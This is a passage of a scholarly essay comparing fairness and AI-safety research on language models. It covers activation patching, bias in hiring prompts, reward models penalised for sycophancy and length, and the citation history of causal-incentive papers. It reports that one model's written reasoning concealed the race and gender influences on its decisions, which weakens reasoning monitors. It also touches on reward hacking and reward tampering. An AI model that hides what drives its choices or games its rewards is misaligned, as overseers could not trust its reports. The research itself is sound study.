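The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that activation. Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points in the largest GPT-2, and restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers also froze some modules at their noisy values during the third run to isolate a path-specific effect. They then edited the weights of a single module to insert new facts, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits generalised best in the layers where tracing had found the largest effects.

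Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with showing that language models are "a natural case" for mediation analysis, and with introducing it to find neurons behind biased assumptions about gender. Yonatan Belinkov worked on both papers. Pearl's work supplies the definitions of direct and indirect effects, but treating a neuron as the mediator came later, and Meng and colleagues adapted that method from the study of bias to study factual recall. The method had other sources too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists both the bias study and another 2020 paper, by Geiger and colleagues, among the works that swap activations between inputs.

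The general technique is now called activation patching. It usually copies an activation from a run on a second prompt, which makes noise unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls it a variant of causal mediation analysis, citing Pearl and Vig et al. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) discusses it as a method for working out what a network computes.

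Many who adopted patching for safety research were not part of the community of language researchers who had studied models' internals for years. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this division, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports complaints that the newer community was "rediscovering" existing methods. The methods papers on patching, at least, acknowledged the earlier work.

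### What a patch can show

By 2026, patching was routine. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes causal tracing and activation patching as standard tools, and *PatchLens* (2026) teaches patching to people outside the field. Testing every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching with a linear approximation called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines the errors in this approximation.

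Researchers now study both bias and unsafe behaviour by replacing activations inside a model and measuring how its output changes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts that make the same request in wording associated with women or with men. Copying activations from one version to the other changes the output most when done in layers 0 to 7. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe inputs to models that read both text and images, then copies activations in either direction to see whether the safety verdict changes. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for the neurons that cause refusals in ten such models. It sets a candidate neuron to its average value on safe queries while the model processes a harmful one, and measures how far the probability of refusal falls. It also compares each candidate with 300 control neurons and repeats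 the search to find backup neurons that take over when one is disabled.

Because fairness and safety studies share this method, they also share its weaknesses. The position paper *Position* (2026) lists three assumptions that researchers often leave unstated: that the patched components account for every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric captures the property of interest. The third assumption is a concern in *It's How You Ask*, which measures any change in the model's output, whether or not the change disadvantages anyone.

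The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns about the second assumption. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose a model has three activations. The first and third are 1 when a text is about a woman and 0 when it is about a man, while the second is always 0. The output is the sum of the second and third, so the third causes the entire gender gap of 1 and the first has no effect.

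A researcher patches the direction in which the first and second activations rise together. Copying the woman's value along that direction into the man's run changes his first two activations from 0 and 0 to ½ and ½. His output rises by ½ because the patch has switched on the second activation, which never varies in ordinary use. The rise could be mistaken for evidence that half the gap runs through this direction.

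Researchers also use patching to repair models, for instance to block a prompt that got past the model's refusals. *PatchBench* (2026) tests whether such a repair also blocks close variants of the harmful prompt, and whether it leaves responses to similarly worded harmless prompts unchanged. Repairs meant to reduce bias need the same two kinds of test.

### Hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied interpretability to discrimination in hiring. They told language models to decide which job candidates to interview. In the main experiments, they used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They tested four warnings against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

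With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

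Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps remained after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's careers page, so that language didn't explain them.

Some safety researchers have proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. A test of fairness in hiring therefore exposed a weakness in a safety measure.

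Their remedy changes the activations instead of the prompt. At each layer, they average the activations over texts about one group and over texts about the other. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along it. They then replace every activation vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. This puts every candidate at the same point along the direction for race, and a second edit does the same for gender. Marshall and colleagues had described this kind of edit in a paper on how models refuse requests, so here a method did travel from safety research to fairness.

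The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, even though the directions came from short synthetic texts rather than résumés. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by between 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. The edit requires access to a model's activations, and the researchers tested it only on open models. An employer that rents a commercial model usually lacks this access and depends on the company that runs the model to make the edit.

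In another test, the researchers removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni group. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap too. Karvonen and Marks accept that a college signals more than race, but consider this reduction the strongest evidence that the models were inferring race.

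The example with three activations is a reason for some caution. In that example, setting everyone to the midpoint along the misleading direction would halve the gender gap, although none of the gap ran through that direction. Race is still the most likely explanation for the college result, because the direction used to obtain it came from texts unrelated to these colleges.

### A changed name and a changed person

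Swapping the name on a résumé is an intervention on the text that shows how the model responds to the name when the rest of the résumé is fixed. Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to the applicant if she had belonged to another group, in which case much of the résumé might have been different.

In the example of the invented employer, a name swap would detect the 3 points that come through the direct arrow but miss the 10 that come through training. A hiring model could therefore pass every name-swap test and still be counterfactually unfair.

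The prompt about the nurse is further from a counterfactual about a person, because changing it to "The man said that" deletes the occupation instead of changing only the nurse's gender. Vig and colleagues treat each sentence as an "individual" and borrow the principle from fairness research that similar individuals should get similar treatment. They also cite Kusner and colleagues on counterfactual fairness. Replacing a word gives a precise counterfactual for a sentence, but not for a nurse's life.

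Editing text avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to switching a person's race. But names can also suggest age or social class, so researchers still have to decide what a change of name stands for.

This limitation matters less for safety. A researcher who wants to know which words in a request make a model refuse it can find out directly by editing the request, because the text itself is what they are studying. In a study of discrimination, editing an application tests only for discrimination that starts when the model reads it.

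### Length, flattery and race in one penalty

Companies often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and discrimination as the same fault, dependence on a spurious factor $Z$. They want a reward model $r$ to be *counterfactually invariant*, a condition they take from Veitch and colleagues (2021):

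$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. With race as $Z$, this closely resembles counterfactual fairness.

The researchers can't check the condition directly because, as they note, it is very hard to write the 50-word response that a given 100-word response would have been. Instead, they sort responses into bins by the value of $Z$ and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. If the distributions were equal, the rewards would satisfy demographic parity, with bins in place of groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, the same gap that Silva's counterexample showed in counterfactual fairness. A second version applies the penalty separately to the responses people preferred and those they rejected, which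 corresponds to equalized odds.

To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then counted the test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses were sycophantic.

| Reward model | Prompts with only sycophantic responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty over all responses | 62.6% |
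| Penalty within preferred and within rejected responses | 19.8% |

The design of the data may explain why the second version did better. Suppose a reward model's scores did not depend on the phrase, and it gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one. Responses with the phrase would average 0.8 and those without it 0.2, because the researchers had linked the phrase to the better answer. Only the first penalty would count against this ideal model. So invariance does not require equal distributions in these data. As Anthis and Veitch argued about fairness, the right statistical test depends on how the data came about.

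The penalty gave better results on length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The results on reviews were less consistent. The second version almost eliminated a false link between mentions of price and positive ratings in restaurant reviews, but in film reviews that mention music, it also cut accuracy from 74% to 56%.

The researchers measured discrimination with questions about decisions such as who should get a loan. The prompts for the following scores stated a person's age but suggested race and gender only through the name. Lower scores mean less discrimination.

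| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Penalty over all responses | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |
| Penalty within preferred and within rejected responses | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |

On average, both versions reduced discrimination. Most of the improvement was for age, the only attribute the prompts stated explicitly. The first version hardly changed the race score, and the second made the gender score worse.

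In this experiment, $Z$ is again a property of a text. The researchers selected training conversations by keywords and sorted them into 60 combinations of age, gender and race. The keywords included "old", "black" and "white", so a conversation about an old laptop may have counted as one about age. The penalty discourages rewards that vary with these words, but this is only loosely related to how the final model will treat an applicant.

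The later paper *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the causal and non-causal parts of a reward model's internal representation and tests the result on length and sycophancy, which are easier to call spurious than a demographic attribute is. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true, so the user has to decide which factors a reward should ignore. One of their test prompts asks whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should get priority for a kidney transplant. Someone who thinks age is medically relevant would object to a reward model that ignored it there, but the penalty cannot distinguish a factor that may be relevant, such as age, from a spurious one, such as flattery.

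## Who worked with, cited and thanked whom?

Fairness and safety researchers who study language models often use the same methods, but they could do so without learning anything from each other. Published papers provide some evidence of who learned from whom through their author lists, citations and acknowledgements of people who commented on drafts.

A citation may support a step in an argument, or it may only show referees that the authors know the field. One test is whether the argument would still stand without the citation. An acknowledgement shows that somebody discussed the work with the authors, not that the discussion changed anything. Joint authorship is stronger evidence, and the strongest is a concept that one group defined and the other altered for its own problem. This is borrowing if it happens in only one direction, and exchange if each group takes something from the other.

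### Four reference lists

Much of the contact occurred in a few papers on agents' incentives, all of which Everitt helped write. The table compares four of them. Its count of works on fairness and discrimination includes Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's study of Berkeley and Cathy O'Neil's popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The last row lists only people who wrote a fairness paper that appears in the table or in one of the four reference lists.

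| | Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Ashurst and colleagues, 2022 | Farquhar and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the reference list | 70 | 44 | 45 | 29 |
| Works on fairness or discrimination | 11 | 6 | 27 | 0 |
| Cites Kusner and colleagues, 2017? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cites Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cites Chiappa on path-specific fairness? | yes | no | yes | no |
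| Cites Nabi and Shpitser on fair inference? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cites Pearl's *Causality*? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness researchers thanked | Chiappa, Jiang | Chiappa, Ashurst | Isaac | none |

All four lists share only two works, *Causality* and a 2001 paper by Lauritzen and Nilsson on decision problems in which the decision-maker has limited information. The first belongs to causal inference and the second to decision analysis, so neither comes from fairness or safety research.

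### From a passing mention to a theorem

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues cited the papers by Kusner and colleagues and by Kilbertus and colleagues only in a group of seven references, supporting the remark that causal graphs allow a nuanced account of the Berkeley case. Their argument does not depend on either paper. Chiappa's paper matters much more, because they present their test, which asks whether a university would gain from inferring gender, as an alternative to her framework of labelling paths fair or unfair.

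By 2021, Everitt and colleagues no longer cited Chiappa's paper, although they thanked her, and they had moved Kusner and colleagues' definition into the statement of a theorem. They describe the question of which changes an optimal policy responds to as "a central problem in fairness and AI safety". They cite one work from each field in support: Kusner and colleagues' paper, and "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), a safety paper by Hadfield-Menell and others about an agent with an off-switch.

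Everitt and colleagues also changed the concept of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues had defined it for a predictor, and a fairness researcher would usually check one predictor at a time. Everitt and colleagues define it for a policy, so it covers any decision an agent makes from what it observes, and they consider all the optimal policies at once. They add that the same approach works for any definition of fairness, because training rewards a given kind of unfairness if every optimal policy exhibits it.

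The theorem needs the definition, so the citation is more than a courtesy. But at this stage it is still borrowing, because the authors all worked in the incentives group and nothing in the paper required a fairness researcher to take up their ideas.

### What each side brought in 2022

The next paper had authors from both sides. Ashurst was at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and Carey was at Oxford. Chiappa and Everitt both worked at DeepMind, which may be why they met. People in this group were often thanked in one paper before they coauthored a later one. The 2021 paper had thanked Ashurst and Chiappa, and the 2019 paper had thanked Carey and Langlois, who then became joint first authors on the 2020 and 2021 papers.

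The joint paper drew on ideas from both fields. From fairness research, Ashurst and colleagues took total variation, the gap between groups that Zhang and Bareinboim had used in 2018, and turned it into a measure of what training adds. They adapted the music course example from a 2019 paper by Chiappa and William Isaac. They also generalised that paper's observation about linear models into a theorem about incentives. The observation itself went back to the red-car example in "Counterfactual fairness", by Kusner and colleagues, and the joint paper credits both sources.

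The incentives group contributed the practice of drawing a prediction as a decision and its accuracy as a utility, along with the test for value of information. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Zhang and Bareinboim had already connected equalized odds with the causal mechanisms behind the data, but they reasoned about an already trained model. The group's contribution allowed the joint paper to include the training objective in the diagram and examine what an optimal predictor must do. Its simulations used PyCID, a free software library for causal influence diagrams that Fox, Everitt, Carey and others had written. The Causal Incentives Working Group, an association of researchers who work on these diagrams, hosts the library in its online code repository.

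The collaboration also produced an incentive test based on path-specific effects, which Everitt and colleagues had postponed in 2021.

There is some evidence that the collaboration changed how Chiappa saw her own method. The joint paper warns about influence that moves from an unfair path to a fair one. The warning applies most directly to methods that constrain training, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, but the paper adds that methods which only learn the causal model behind the data "might still carry some risk". Chiappa's method corrects each person's features after learning such a model, and the same passage lists it among the approaches that overlook what happens on fair paths. The best sign that ideas moved in both directions is that she co-wrote a criticism that covers her own earlier work and depends on the incentive analysis.

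The papers also differ in the limitations they acknowledge. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed technical ones, such as the need for a known graph. Ashurst and colleagues add that sorting people into groups raises practical and ethical difficulties, citing Kohler-Hausmann, one of the critics who argue that race is not a separate trait that a modeller can switch. They also warn that a narrow definition of fairness may lead people to overlook real injustices.

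The 2019 paper had already mentioned a similar objection by Heckerman and Shachter from decision analysis, so the problem came into Everitt's papers from two different literatures.

The joint paper draws on the incentives group's work only for technical tools. Of the 45 works in its reference list, two come from that group: the 2021 paper and the software library. The joint paper cites nothing on reward tampering, manipulation or the control of advanced AI, and it does not mention that its central theorems grew out of worries about agents that seize control of their rewards.

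### The same construction without the citation

Farquhar and colleagues' paper on path-specific objectives is the safety paper most likely to have been influenced by path-specific fairness. It uses the same construction as Chiappa and Gillam's 2018 paper, but it cites no fairness research.

Carey and Everitt, two of the paper's three authors, knew the work on path-specific fairness that it doesn't cite. Both also worked on the joint paper with Chiappa, which AAAI, a large AI conference, published in the same year. That paper cites work on path-specific fairness by Chiappa, by Nabi and Shpitser, and by Zhang, Wu and Wu. A year earlier, Everitt and Carey had also cited "Learning optimal fair policies" (2019), in which Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser choose a policy subject to limits on path-specific effects. The later paper doesn't cite this work either, although it is a close precedent for training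 an agent on a path-specific objective.

Farquhar and colleagues credit different sources for their idea. They take the definition of a path-specific effect directly from Pearl, and they describe their method as a generalisation of a proposal that Taylor published in 2016 on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. Taylor suggested that an agent could pursue an objective while ignoring its influence through some chosen part of the world. The agent would judge its options as if that part had the values it would have had after some natural decision. Farquhar and colleagues extend this to repeated decisions, in which delicate and ordinary parts of the world affect each other. They list six lines of earlier work that their framework covers, all of them about safety.

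They do cite one paper by Nabi and Shpitser, written with Kanki, but it is about medicine. It also optimises a policy using path-specific effects, in a setting with a single time step. The reference list gives its first author as "Razieh, N.", apparently Razieh Nabi with her names reversed. This may be just a careless entry, but it would have made it harder for a reader to connect the medical paper with her work on fairness.

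Two explanations fit these facts. Carey and Everitt may have become more familiar with path-specific effects by working with Chiappa, then written for readers who didn't need the fairness references. Or the safety paper may not have drawn on fairness research at all, because Pearl and Taylor had already supplied all its parts. The second seems more likely, because Taylor's proposal is older than Chiappa and Gillam's paper, and Carey and colleagues had already defined control incentives in 2020 through the indirect effect of a decision, crediting the idea to Pearl and to Robins and Greenland. But a reference list can't rule out an influence that authors didn't mention.

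Because of the omission, readers of the safety paper would not have found a relevant tool. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that one could "in some cases" bound their objective where experiments can't determine it, but they don't name a method. *PC-Fairness* offers one for path-specific counterfactuals, and two members of the group cite it in their joint paper with Chiappa.

### One theorem, found more than once

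A footnote in *Agent Incentives* records another case of similar work done independently. Everitt and colleagues proved in their 2019 preprint that the graphical test for value of information can't be improved. After the preprint appeared online, two 2020 papers proved the same result without drawing on it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim were studying how a machine can learn by imitating an expert who sees things it doesn't. Lee and Bareinboim were studying where a decision-maker should intervene and what to observe. Their version of the result also covers several decisions.

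Zhang and Bareinboim had written the 2018 fairness papers on which Ashurst and colleagues later built. These two researchers and a group that worked on agents' incentives arrived at the same theorem, both starting from Pearl's graphs and the older literature on decisions. According to the footnote, the discoveries were independent. Without that note, a reader could easily have taken the match as evidence that one group had learned from the other.

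### Who used the incentive papers?

In a 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues listed six papers that had used causal influence diagrams to study incentives. These covered reward tampering and agents that learn values, that people can interrupt or redirect, or that don't seek power. All six were about safety, and Everitt was an author of three. The list may have been incomplete, but Everitt and colleagues had good reason to mention any outside fairness application they knew of, because fairness was one of their paper's two main examples. The paper ends with the hope that incentive analysis will contribute to "more fair and safe AI systems".

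The incentives group had only brief contact with research on strategic classification. The group and Miller, Milli and Hardt cited each other, but neither adopted a concept from the other's work. The 2021 paper combined the 2019 and 2020 preprints but left out Carey and colleagues' footnote crediting Miller and colleagues, which its argument did not need.

A few researchers have moved between the two subjects outside this series of papers. In 2021, Kasirzadeh wrote one paper with Smart criticising the social categories in counterfactual fairness, and another with Evans about recommenders that manipulate their users. Farquhar, whose 2022 paper cites no fairness research, was the first author of *MONA* in 2025. *MONA* tests a safety method on a language model that discriminates by nationality when it assesses loans. Using discrimination as a test problem in this way needs much less contact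 between the fields than sharing a theory does.

### Readers and funders

Most of the people who commented on drafts came from the incentives side. All four papers in the table thank James Fox, first author on the PyCID paper, and the last three thank Lewis Hammond, who had worked with Fox and Everitt on influence diagrams with several agents. Even in the joint fairness paper, five of the eight people Ashurst and colleagues thank also appear in the acknowledgements of at least one of the other three papers. Of the eight, only Isaac, Chiappa's co-author in 2019, had written any of the fairness papers they cite.

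The 2019 paper thanks a wider group of 18 people, including Chiappa and Ray Jiang, who published a fairness paper together the following year. Most of the others it both thanks and cites had written about safety, including Stuart Armstrong, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike.

One grant supported both kinds of work. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave it to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the 2021 paper, the joint fairness paper and the paper on path-specific objectives all acknowledge it. Farquhar and colleagues also had support from DeepMind, a British training programme in cyber security and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The shared grant evidently didn't lead to shared references, since two of the papers it supported came out in the same year, one citing 27 works on fairness and the other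 none.

The connection also depended on very few people. Everitt co-wrote all four papers in the table and the 2020 preprint. Carey co-wrote all of them except the first, which thanks him. Chiappa co-wrote only one but advised on two others, and no other fairness researcher appears as often.
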